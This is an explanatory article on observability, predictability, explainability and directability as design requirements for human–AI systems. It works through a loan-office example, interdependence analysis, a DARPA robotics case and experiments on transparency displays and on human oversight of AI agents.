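# Observability, predictability, explainability and directability as design requirements for human–AI systems

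## The four requirements and where they come from

Observability, predictability, explainability and directability are four requirements for the design of AI systems that people work with or are subject to. A system is observable if it makes its relevant status and its information about the team, task and surroundings available to others who can interpret them. It is predictable if its behaviour is regular enough for others to rely on when planning their own actions. It is explainable if it can give others the reasons for its behaviour in a form they can use. It is directable if people can change what it does and it can influence what they do. Observability, predictability and directability come from research on how people and robots work together, and explainability was added in 2020. Papers abbreviate the set as OPED, or OPD when they leave out explainability.

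Suppose a person applies to a bank for a loan, a model scores the application and recommends refusal, and a loan officer accepts the recommendation. The applicant wants to know that the bank is dealing with the application, which facts it used, what sort of answer to expect and when, why the answer was no, and how to correct a wrong figure or get a second look. The loan officer needs to know which data the model had and lacked, and which kinds of applicant it tends to misjudge. The officer also needs reasons sound enough to give the applicant, and the authority to overrule the model. The bank's managers care less about this applicant than about the thousands of similar ones. They need to see the pattern of refusals, anticipate how the model will behave if the economy changes, account for it to an auditor, and be able to withdraw it. Members of the public, most of whom will never apply, have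 a stake in whether refusals fall harder on some groups than on others, why any such gap exists, what the bank will do next, and whether they have a way to make it stop. A single screen or letter would rarely serve two of these parties equally well.

### Joint activity and interdependence

The oldest source of the requirements is the study of conversation. In *Using Language*, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark (1996) asked readers to imagine Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers doing their waltz steps in separate rooms. Each would still move correctly, but neither would be waltzing. Clark called what was missing joint action, and thought that speaking and listening also depended on it. One of Clark's plainer examples of a joint activity is a customer buying shampoo from a drugstore clerk. Neither can complete the sale alone, and they have to signal to each other to complete it together. Clark considered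 even the signal a joint act, because someone else has to take it up.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea to robots. It defines joint activity as work in which each party's actions depend on the other's over a series of steps, and interdependence as the set of relationships through which the parties manage those dependencies. A hard dependency is one the parties must meet to do the work at all, and a soft one is an opportunity to do it better.

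In a later paper, Clark describes two students who assembled a TV stand in about 15 minutes. In a job like this, a dependency is hard if a panel will not stay upright unless one person holds it while the other drives in the screws. It is soft if one student could manage alone but the other points out that the shelf is upside down. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies. They offer this as an observation and do not support it with measurements, but it matters in practice because a designer who lists only what the machine cannot do alone will miss soft dependencies such as warnings, progress reports and offers of help.

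Meeting one dependency also tends to create another. In their example, a blind person who takes a guide dog gains a navigator but now needs to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, if the bank buys a scoring model because its staff cannot read every application closely, it has to work out when the score is wrong and who may set it aside.

### From joint activity to three requirements

An early version of the list contained only observability and directability. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because the people make up for uncommunicative machines. They wanted designers to build in both properties from the beginning. Their definition of observability included predictability, since it covered what the machine will do next as well as what it is doing now.

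Two 2004 papers, with several authors in common, tied this engineering complaint to Clark's work. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) generalised Clark's concepts to team coordination, which in this account depends on members' ability to predict one another. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) listed four requirements for people in joint activity. They must agree, often tacitly, to work together (the Basic Compact), be mutually predictable, be mutually directable, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

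Klein and colleagues doubted that any current or foreseeable machine could enter fully into such a compact. At best, they imagined a partner like a young child or a novice. Their ten challenges describe what even a limited partner would have to do. Ten years later, Johnson and colleagues grouped most of these challenges under three headings.

| Challenge (2004) | What the machine would have to do | Heading in 2014 |
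|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal when it cannot carry on | Predictability |
| 2. Adequate models | Keep track of what the others intend and whether they are in trouble | Predictability |
| 3. Mutual predictability | Act predictably, and anticipate the others | Predictability |
| 4. Directability | Let people adjust its behaviour as conditions change | Directability |
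| 5. Revealing status and intentions | Make its state, targets and next actions obvious | Observability |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Read the others' signals of status and intention | Observability |
| 7. Goal negotiation | Convey its goals and revise them when the situation changes | Directability |
| 8. Collaboration | Treat plans as tentative and open to negotiation | Runs through the whole approach |
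| 9. Attention management | Point others to what matters without swamping them | Observability |
| 10. Cost control | Keep down the effort that coordination takes | Not directly addressed |

None of the four requirements limits the time and effort people spend working with the system. On this point, Johnson and colleagues say only that their interdependence analysis, a table-based method for rating who can do and who can support each part of a task, helps designers put effort where it is likely to be useful. The omission matters in a loan office, where every extra display and explanation takes up some of an officer's day.

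Each of their definitions of the three requirements has a second part that is easy to overlook. Observability includes noticing and interpreting what others reveal. Klein, Woods and colleagues saw the need for this at an army exercise, where a critical event appeared on a large shared display but the brigade commander still had to telephone a staff officer, because the commander could not tell whether the officer had noticed it. Predictability includes taking the other party's likely actions into account in one's own plans. Directability includes suggestions and well-timed warnings as well as orders and role assignments, since these also change what the hearer does.

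Johnson and colleagues also warn against maximizing the three. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so designers should aim for enough of each to support the relationships the team relies on.

This scheme has no separate category for questions about why a system acted as it did. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study in which scientists working with a robot in the desert had trouble understanding why it had made certain decisions, and they classify this as a prediction problem.

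### Explainability and the three levels

Peeters, van Diggelen and colleagues, all at the Dutch research organisation TNO, made "why?" a separate requirement, explainability, in *Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society* (2020). They reached the requirements through a much wider debate about how AI will affect society, in which they distinguish three positions. On the technology-centred view, AI will come to outperform people at everything, and people should increasingly keep out of its way. On the human-centred view, AI is a limited tool, brittle in new situations and without moral judgement, so people must stay in control of it. On the collective view, intelligence belongs to groups of people and machines, and the main danger is effects of the whole system that are hard for anyone to oversee. This view takes its slogan, "no AI is an island", from Johnson and Vera (2019), who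 also hold that a machine's intelligence as a teammate is its ability to manage interdependence.

In *Human and AI*, a conference talk the year before, van Diggelen (2019) had proposed a remedy for each position: programming human values into the system, applying AI sparingly, or detecting and redirecting undesirable developments. The last of these, the remedy for the collective view, already comes close to observability and directability.

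Peeters and colleagues do not choose between the three views. They think each camp has been looking at different applications: game-playing programs seem to support the technology-centred view, messy real-world tasks the human-centred one, and the side effects of route planners and delivery platforms the collective one. Their framework therefore has three levels. At the level of the AI component, developers improve qualities such as speed, reliability and accuracy on test data. At the level of the team, people and AI systems work together, and designers shape how the machine interacts and train the people. At the level of society, many such teams operate side by side, and the relevant values are ones like fairness and sustainability, which no single person or component can have. Earlier, the paper also describes an organisational level between team and society, but the framework omits it.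 The bank in the loan example therefore doesn't clearly fit any level, because it is larger than a team and much smaller than society.

The framework has three design principles. First, designers should pursue goals from all three perspectives at once. Second, they should keep doing so throughout the product's life, because a system that learns in use can go wrong after release. In 2016, for example, Twitter users fed Microsoft's chatbot Tay racist and misogynist abuse, and the company took it down after one day. Third, designers should provide observability, predictability, explainability and directability at every level.

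The argument for the requirements rests on the demand for lifelong effort. People can keep correcting a system only if they know how things stand, where they are heading and how to change them. Observability, predictability and directability follow fairly directly from this. Explainability does not quite follow, and the paper supports it with only a one-line definition and a citation. The case of the refused applicant offers a better argument, because someone who will never deal with this bank again has little use for a forecast of its next decision but can still reasonably want to know why it refused them.

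Four requirements at three levels make twelve combinations, and Peeters and colleagues say designers must satisfy each in some way. They give specific examples for four of the twelve.

| | Observability | Predictability | Explainability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI component | A loan system shows the user that it is processing a request | – | The system tells the applicant why it refused | – |
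| Team | – | – | – | – |
| Society | Journalists monitor AI applications for discrimination | – | – | Journalists draw public attention to what they find |

The journalists are from ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. The authors also mention REELER, a European research project in which "alignment experts" mediate between the values of different stakeholders, as an attempt to foster all four requirements, but they do not assign it to a level. The empty team row is odd because research on teams produced three of the four requirements. The authors give no example of predictability at any level. They also give no threshold for any combination, comparable to the 2014 rule of having enough to support the relationships in play. They leave further design methods to future research, so for now designers have to fill the remaining cells themselves.

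The scheme's basis in teamwork is also harder to apply to society as a whole. For Klein, Woods and colleagues, joint activity begins with an agreement to work together. An applicant and a lender may be close enough to Clark's customer and clerk to meet that condition. But a citizen who never applies for a loan has made no such agreement and shares no task with the bank's model, so the argument from teamwork does not apply. The argument from continual correction does, but it concerns what a society would need in order to steer its technology, and no experiment supports it.

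### Transparency, interpretability and trust

Other terms overlap with these four requirements. The US National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "transparency" to mean that people can understand and predict a system. It divides transparency into a real-time display of what the system is doing and after-the-fact explanations of why. Transparency in this sense covers observability, predictability and explainability, but not directability. For example, a lender could be fully transparent about its model and still give applicants no way to contest a decision.

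Interpretability is a property of the model. A person can follow how an interpretable, or "white-box", model gets from its inputs to its output, whereas deep learning usually produces a "black box". Explainability concerns whether the person who asks for an explanation gets one they can use. A short scoring formula may be interpretable to the statistician who wrote it but useless to an applicant given a printout of it.

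The National Academies committee adopts a definition of trust as a person's attitude, the belief that an agent will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Because trust belongs to the person, it is a poor measure of whether a system meets the four requirements. The committee cites studies in which explanations created a risk of over-reliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong, even though the explanations gave people no substantive new information.

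### What became of the scheme

Since 2020, researchers have mostly kept to three requirements. The aviation project SafeTeam uses OPD in its *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), and *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) presents coactive design through the same three dimensions. A position paper, *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), builds on coactive design and common ground but acknowledges that coactive design remains complex and challenging to put into practice. The National Academies glossary has entries for explainability and directability but none for observability or predictability. All four appear in a set of university lecture notes, *Terms & definitions*, which credit Peeters and colleagues. Other direct reuse seems rare, and there appears to be no published test of the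 twelve combinations as a set.

No other scheme has clearly replaced this one either. In *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026) still find that the field lacks systematic models to guide the design and evaluation of systems that combine human and artificial intelligence. One of those colleagues, Catholijn Jonker, also co-wrote the 2014 coactive design paper. The word "team" is itself loosely defined. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) distinguishes several sub-types and gives researchers a checklist covering how many people and AI systems there are, what roles each performs, and how they interact. A team-level requirement is hard to specify until a designer has answered those questions.

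It is unclear whether requirements drawn up for robots and cockpit automation still fit agents built on language models. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) lists principles such as setting expectations, negotiating control and repairing failures, which overlap with predictability and directability. It argues that guidelines from the era of scripted agents still apply, because they reflect the relationship between person and agent rather than how the agent works inside. The same reasoning would support keeping the four requirements. It seems weakest for predictability. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose courses of action are open-ended and whose objectives can change over time, which makes it hard for a teammate to plan around them.

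## Deriving the requirements from a task

To make a system observable, developers need to know who has to see what, at which point in the work, and what that person will do with the information. They can work this out from the task itself using interdependence analysis, the method that Johnson and colleagues published alongside their three requirements.

### The steps of the analysis

Designers begin with an ordinary task analysis, which breaks the job into subtasks. They then list the capacities (knowledge, skills, abilities and resources) that each subtask requires. A robot that fetches a can of soda, for example, needs the refrigerator's location, the ability to open the door, and enough battery charge.

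The designers then list the possible ways to divide the roles. In each division one party is the performer, who does the main work of the subtask, and the others are supporters. One person and one machine give two divisions, since either can perform while the other supports. The designers colour a cell for each party in each division. The colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

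| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Has to help, because the performer cannot manage alone |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help, so the performer has to work alone |

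The pattern of colours points to relationships that might be worth supporting. Orange beside orange marks a hard dependency. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. A yellow or green supporter marks a soft dependency. A person might confirm that the object in front of the robot is a coffee mug, or the robot might find the shortest route faster than the person could. A red supporter means that nobody can help the performer, so the designers have to make the performer dependable on its own.

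The designers then choose which relationships to support and write requirements for them. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis on driving vehicles remotely. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one, and a person looking at a picture could help. For the robot to use that help, the person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), and the person's answer must change what the robot does (directability). The robot must also ask before it proceeds whenever it needs assistance (predictability). Fong's solution was a handheld screen with an image of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the designers had decided to do without the person's help, none of these requirements would have applied.

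After building a mechanism, the designers recheck the whole table, since a change in one place can create or remove dependencies in another.

### Checking an applicant's income

Suppose a bank uses an AI reader to check the income that loan applicants declare. The AI reader extracts figures from payslips and bank statements but cannot contact anyone. The table below is illustrative, and its ratings are guesses about such a system.

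| Subtask | Capacity needed | Reader performs | Officer supports | Officer performs | Reader supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read pay figures from payslips | Reading scans and phone photographs | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Match pay to deposits in bank statements | Comparing many dates and sums | Green | Red | Yellow | Yellow |
| Find out why pay and deposits differ | Knowing common causes and questioning the applicant | Orange | Orange | Green | Green |
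| Judge whether the income will last | Knowing the trade and the employer | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |

The bank might have the reader perform the first two subtasks and the officer the last two. That avoids every orange cell, but it creates a dependency that the colours do not show, because the officer can look into a discrepancy only if the reader reports it. The bank could then write requirements like these:

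- The officer can see each doubtful pay figure next to the part of the scan it came from (observability).
- The reader flags a figure whenever pay minus deductions does not equal take-home pay, or whenever its confidence falls below a level the bank has fixed, and it waits for the officer before using that figure (predictability).
- The officer can correct a figure, and the reader recalculates the income and keeps the correction if the applicant uploads more documents (directability).
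- For every month in which pay and deposits differ, the officer can see both amounts and the documents behind them (observability).

The officer's cell for matching deposits is red, so the bank does not need a display that lets the officer follow the matching line by line.

A yellow rating doesn't show whether a reader flags its own likely errors. One reader might misread blurred scans and flag them, while another misreads them but reports full confidence. The officer can correct the first reader's errors, but the flagging rule catches the second reader's errors only when they make the arithmetic inconsistent. A careful designer would therefore also have the officer check a random sample of unflagged figures.

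None of these requirements concerns reasons, because no step in the 2014 method produces requirements of that kind. An earlier version of the table, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), did cover reasons. It listed what each party depends on the other for, and a person who had to approve a computer's choice depended on the computer for its reasoning and confidence level. By the same logic, if the officer has to approve the reader's income total, the explainability requirement is that the reader should explain why it counted one deposit as pay and left out another.

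### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The main worked case in the 2014 paper is the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Members of the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) helped write the paper. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified, and each operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The three tasks were crossing mud, hills and debris; connecting a hose to a spigot and turning a valve; and getting into a vehicle, driving it and getting out. Teams attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt, and did not know the details beforehand.

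DARPA limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous robots. The IHMC team accepted the penalty for using more bandwidth and concentrated on how the robot and its operator would work together. The team's table for picking up the hose led to different decisions for different subtasks. Network delay kept the operator from helping much with the robot's balance, so the team put a lot of effort into reliable walking software. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team wrote no software for that. Neither the operator nor the robot could position the hand reliably, so the team let both try.

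The operator worked with a three-dimensional model of the scene. The operator dragged a virtual hose into place to show the robot where the real one was, and dragged it again when the robot's estimate of its own position drifted. The operator used virtual arms for 99% of arm commands, and these turned red if the real arms could not reach the requested pose. The team also kept a way to control single joints, and three of the five hose runs would have failed without it.

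The team learned most from trying to automate the grasp. It recorded the steps of a successful grasp as a script that the robot could replay. Many replays failed because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the operator no longer had a chance to do so. The team then let the operator preview and run one step at a time, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could still only abort and write a new script. Finally, the team let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the competition, the robot ran about ten scripts per hose run, half of them without intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

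IHMC came first with 52 of a possible 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute had 39 and MIT had 34.

This is weak evidence for the method. IHMC was one team, and it differed from the others in many ways, including its people and software. Good walking software may explain part of its lead, since its robot fell 12 times while most of the other leading teams' robots fell 19 times or more. Nobody tested the method by having similar teams build interfaces with and without the table. The people who developed the method also wrote the account of its success, and they concede that a creative designer could have produced the same features without it.

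The script's history is somewhat better evidence, because the team and the task stayed the same while the designers added one requirement after another. But the paper gives no failure rate for the earlier versions. The history also supports the requirements more than it supports the table, since the team apparently found the fault through trial and error even though the table pointed to it.

Johnson and colleagues' more modest claim, that the method is repeatable, has a little support from elsewhere. In a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Drake et al. (2022) used interdependence analysis to help produce requirements for a crewed aircraft, a drone launched from it and a ground control station. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) still uses coactive design as the basis for the screens on which experts write and supervise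 a robot's behaviour.

### The rule of sufficiency

Johnson and colleagues recommend aiming for enough of each requirement, not the maximum, and they apply the same rule to choosing a mechanism, which only has to meet the requirements that the designers wrote. Fong's picture and yes-or-no question were sufficient, although a richer display was possible, while the script with a preview but no means of correction was insufficient. If several mechanisms are sufficient, designers may prefer one that serves several relationships at once, such as a regular progress report that also shows when a task is complete.

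For the income reader, the rule is a reason not to display a confidence score for every figure on every payslip. The officer needs to see which figures are doubtful, and the other scores would take up attention and might make the flags harder to notice.

Sufficiency has no numerical threshold, so designers judge whether a system meets it by watching the system at work. This suits a robot picking up a hose, where an operator with a good view can see a bad grasp within seconds. But a lender might not learn for a year or more that its officers had been overlooking misread payslips, so it would have to test for this, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many the officers catch.

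### The dispute with levels of automation

The older way to decide what a machine should do is to pick a point on a scale of automation. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated underwater robots. Its usual short form has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

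Johnson and colleagues argued in a 2011 article that these levels are a poor basis for designing teams, mainly because they leave out what the parties need from each other. Two income readers could both be at level 5 even if one showed the scan behind each figure and the other showed only a total. The officer could check the first reader's figures but would have to trust the second's total.

The article also questions the order of the levels. A machine that filters the options it offers may hold most of the power if the person has no other source of options, even though it seems less autonomous than a machine that chooses between them. Autonomy also depends on how one defines the task. A car that can follow a road only when there is no traffic is fully autonomous if that is the whole task. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for "a single elemental decisive step", and later researchers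 extended it to whole systems.

David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who study how people work with automation, defended levels of automation in 2018. They argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that a system can move between levels as it works, and that designers have to decide how much to automate in any case. They also argue that levels give researchers a systematic way to study how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance. The National Academies committee summarises and accepts their case, in a chapter that relies heavily on Endsley's research.

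Studies of different levels of automation support this last argument. They found what researchers call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results while all goes well but can make them worse when the automation fails, because people have come to depend on it. An interdependence table could easily fail to show this, because its colours indicate the officer's ability. An officer who is able to catch a misread payslip may have stopped looking after 500 correct ones.

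The predictions are not precise, however. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a response to Kaber, point out that researchers recognised in 1951 that they needed data on human performance to divide work between people and machines, and that some methods reviewed in 1985 still presumed such data existed. Interdependence analysis has the same weakness, since designers usually have to colour the cells by judgement.

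Levels of autonomy are still used for AI agents, in a form that takes some of the criticism into account. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's capabilities, and describe the controls that go with each level. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to help sort agents by risk, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulation can be based on.

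A regulator could hardly read a separate interdependence table for every task of every product, while a level of automation leaves a developer with most of the design still to do. The two are compatible. The National Academies committee defends levels, but it also counts interdependence analysis among the promising attempts to address a shortage of detailed design methods. The bank could use a level to decide how much authority the reader has, and a table to work out what the officer needs as a result.

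### Tools or teammates

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to treating machines as teammates. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he dismisses the familiar picture of a human hand shaking a robot's and warns that putting autonomy first increases the risk of hidden bias in decisions such as who gets a mortgage. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, explains that the word "teammate" implies shared goals and agency, which makes it unclear who is responsible. A "supertool", by contrast, extends what a person can do and leaves that person in control. This matters in lending, where a bank that described its AI reader as a colleague might find it easier to blame the reader for a wrong refusal.

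Defenders of the teammate idea mostly reply that teamwork is a source of design ideas. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, present teaming as a way to decide which AI capabilities to build and how to build them. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), an exchange on a professional society's online forum, the team researcher Nancy Cooke argued that designers can draw on what is known about how teams form, work and develop. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) keeps the word "teammate" but says it does not imply that the machine is a person.

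Researchers use the word "team" even when the AI is a system that many people would call a tool. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* sorted 53 papers, and the largest group, about a third, studied one AI system assisting one person who makes the final decision.

The reply works well for interdependence analysis, because the officer needs to see the scan behind a doubtful figure whether the reader is called a tool or a teammate, and the table is the same in both cases. It works less well for the parts of teamwork theory that let the machine help set the goals, where Shneiderman's worry about responsibility still applies. Calling the machine a teammate also does not indicate how well it and a person will perform together. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

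### Later versions of the method

One extension, *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024), moves further from Shneiderman's position by treating machines as well as people as agents with intentions. It rates each party's willingness and external factors in addition to its capacity. Including willingness fills a gap, at least for people. Someone may be happy to carry a light object alone but not with a robot. A loan officer may be able to check every flagged figure but unwilling to after weeks of false alarms.

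External factors include permissions. If the bank allows only an officer to record the final income, the reader may have the capacity to do it but not the permission, and the 2014 colours cannot show this. The evidence for the extension is two interviews with two people each and a focus group of five experts, who discussed a search-and-rescue scenario. Participants' responses suggest the table could help people make decisions and communicate, but the study did not test whether it improves teams.

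Another extension makes the analysis executable. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), also from IHMC, introduces joint activity graphs. A graph breaks an activity into smaller ones and records each one's inputs and outputs, how the results combine, and which outputs feed which inputs. It deliberately leaves out who does what, which a separate program decides while the team is working. The paper demonstrates the approach with teams of air and ground vehicles that play capture the flag and adapt when circumstances or the team change. For the income check, a graph would link each payslip figure to the income total and the total to the officer's judgement. If someone corrected a payslip late, the software could alert the officer that a total they had relied on was out of date.

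*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) offers a way to measure interdependence in what a team actually does. It counts two actions by different parties as interdependent if the effects of one are among the preconditions of the other's later action:

$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{t_0}) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k})$$

Here $a_j^{t_0}$ is what party $j$ does at time $t_0$, and $a_i^{t_0+k}$ is what party $i$ does $k$ steps later. In the paper's example, one party passes an onion to another. The exchange counts as constructive only if it contributes to the goal and the parties are not just passing the onion back and forth.

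This gives designers something to count, but it seems to leave out most soft dependencies. A warning that a payslip looks unusual is not a precondition of anything the officer does next, so designers would not count it, even if the officer found it very useful.

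## Observability: showing what the system is doing

An interdependence table can show a bank that its loan officer has to see doubtful payslip figures, but the bank still has to design a display that the officer will look at and understand. In experiments, people who see more of what a system is doing often work faster and trust it more, but they do not reliably get better at catching its mistakes.

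### What to show, to whom and when

The National Academies committee compared published lists of what people need to see. Most include the system's current state, goals, plans and progress. Some add the data it has taken into account, its limits and its confidence. The officer's screen might show that the AI reader checking applicants' income is on the second of three payslips, has no bank statement for March, and is unreliable on handwritten documents.

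Confidence is hard to show well because it covers several kinds of uncertainty. The committee separates uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen next, and whether a decision will turn out well. An officer who knows that a scan is blurred will ask for a better one, but if the reader could not tell whether a payment was wages or a gift, the officer needs to ask the applicant. An officer who sees only a score of 80% can't tell which to do.

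The display also has to show whose turn it is to act. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues advise designers to make every transfer of control clear to both the person and the machine, and to provide background information and enough time to prepare. If the reader stops at a doubtful figure and the officer doesn't know it is waiting, nobody is working on the application.

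The applicant needs little more than a list of the documents received, and a manager needs totals, such as the number of figures officers correct each week. The officer's screen would not help either of them if they could not interpret it.

Researchers disagree about when people should get this information. Some argue that people need live displays because systems that keep learning will change faster than people's mental models (their ideas of what a system can do and when it fails). Others reply that busy operators have no attention to spare and should learn about the system beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) offers some support for the second view. In a simulated ship-collision task, people followed an imperfect aid more and performed better if the instructions had told them which features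 of the situation the aid used. In a second experiment, confidence estimates beside each recommendation brought no benefit. The experiments do not settle the dispute, because they gave people different information as well as giving it at different times.

### The transparency levels model

Many display designers start from the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands it, and projects what will happen next. SAT sets out what a machine must show to support each of these.

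Experiments at the University of Western Australia include a display for each level. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others can detect the vehicle. The importance of each factor varies by mission, and rain, traffic and other conditions along the route change the figures. The table also gives an invented equivalent for the income reader.

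| Level | What the person can see | Vehicle display | Income reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and aiming at | A table with taller rows for the capabilities that matter more on this mission | "Calculating monthly take-home pay: payslip 2 of 3" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Bars comparing the vehicles' final scores on each capability | A list of deposits it counted as pay and deposits it left out |
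| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | A symbol for each factor, such as rain, with the amount it adds to or takes from the score | "Likely income next year: 2,100 to 2,600 a month, as the contract ends in June" |

Level 2 overlaps with explainability because it gives reasons. Level 3 varies the most between studies. The vehicle display shows projected effects but no uncertainty, whereas an influential older experiment mainly added uncertainty at its top level. A "level 3" result from one study may therefore have little relevance to another.

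### Experiments on showing more

In that older experiment, by Mercado and colleagues in 2016, adding reasoning to the display increased correct use of the system's advice by 11% and correct rejection of bad advice by 12%, according to the National Academies committee. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by 14%. Participants did not report a higher workload. Selkowitz and colleagues found better situation awareness when a display included predictions, and Wickens and colleagues' 2022 review of 15 studies also favoured transparency.

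Two studies from 2025 complicate this. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students either no extra information, the bars with final scores, or the bars with the working shown. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one. The extra information improved accuracy only on missions with a recommendation.

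The most useful result for a designer is that adding the working to the final scores sped up correct decisions. These took 14.2 seconds on average with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the scores alone, and 15.7 seconds with both. Students also rated their workload lower with both than with the scores alone. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols in the fullest display. It probably also helped that students could see at a glance which factors the system had missed, whereas those with only a final score had to redo the sum to check it.

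In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let participants switch to the fuller display whenever they liked. Their two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, used a recommender that was right 80% of the time. Participants chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although there was no penalty for using it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions that looked difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not make them more accurate. An officer with a "show details" button might likewise press it for a complicated application and ignore it for a simple one where an error would have serious consequences.

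Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments. Fuller displays made people faster and more trusting, reduced their workload, and helped them accept good advice. They did not help people reject bad advice, and they made people more inclined to agree with the system. The analysis uses two measures from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of right recommendations that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong ones that they accept, then

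$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. A higher $d'$ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative $c$ means that they lean towards agreeing. In the first of the 2025 experiments, $H$ rose from 0.88 to 0.92 with the fuller display. Suppose that $F$ had stayed at 0.40. Then $d'$ would rise from 1.43 to 1.66, which looks like better judgement, even though people would still accept 40% of the wrong advice.

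This matters to a lender that has an officer check for wrong totals, because a fuller display might mostly help the officer approve correct totals sooner. However, the participants were students in two-and-a-half-hour sessions, and experienced officers may learn to use a display better.

### How researchers measure situation awareness

One common method is to stop the task and ask questions. In the 2025 study *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, 66 people supervised two uncrewed ground vehicles in a simulation that paused five times. At each pause they answered questions about what they perceived, what they understood and what they expected next. This technique, called SAGAT, lets researchers compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation. A bank could similarly interrupt an officer and ask which figures the reader had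 yet to confirm, though interruptions are easier to arrange in a simulator than in an office.

Another method is to have people rate themselves. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses the SART questionnaire, which has ten items on the demands of the situation, the attention a person can supply, and their understanding. The usual score is

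$$\text{SART} = \text{understanding} - (\text{demand} - \text{supply})$$

A busy task lowers this score even if the person knows exactly what is going on, and the study acknowledges that the ratings overlap with workload. A more basic problem with self-ratings is that people cannot report what they failed to notice.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved only 28 of 71 planted defects. In 79% of the failures with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. However, planting errors does not show whether a person who missed one failed to see it or failed to understand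 it.

### Following an agent through many steps

The vehicle experiments concerned single decisions that took less than a minute. An AI agent may read files, run programs and change records for much longer before anyone looks. People can follow it through its action log, its progress messages, its requests for approval and its final summary.

Developers often don't publish safety information about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. Only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. The index covers public documents and some correspondence with developers, so customers may be able to see more inside a product than the index records.

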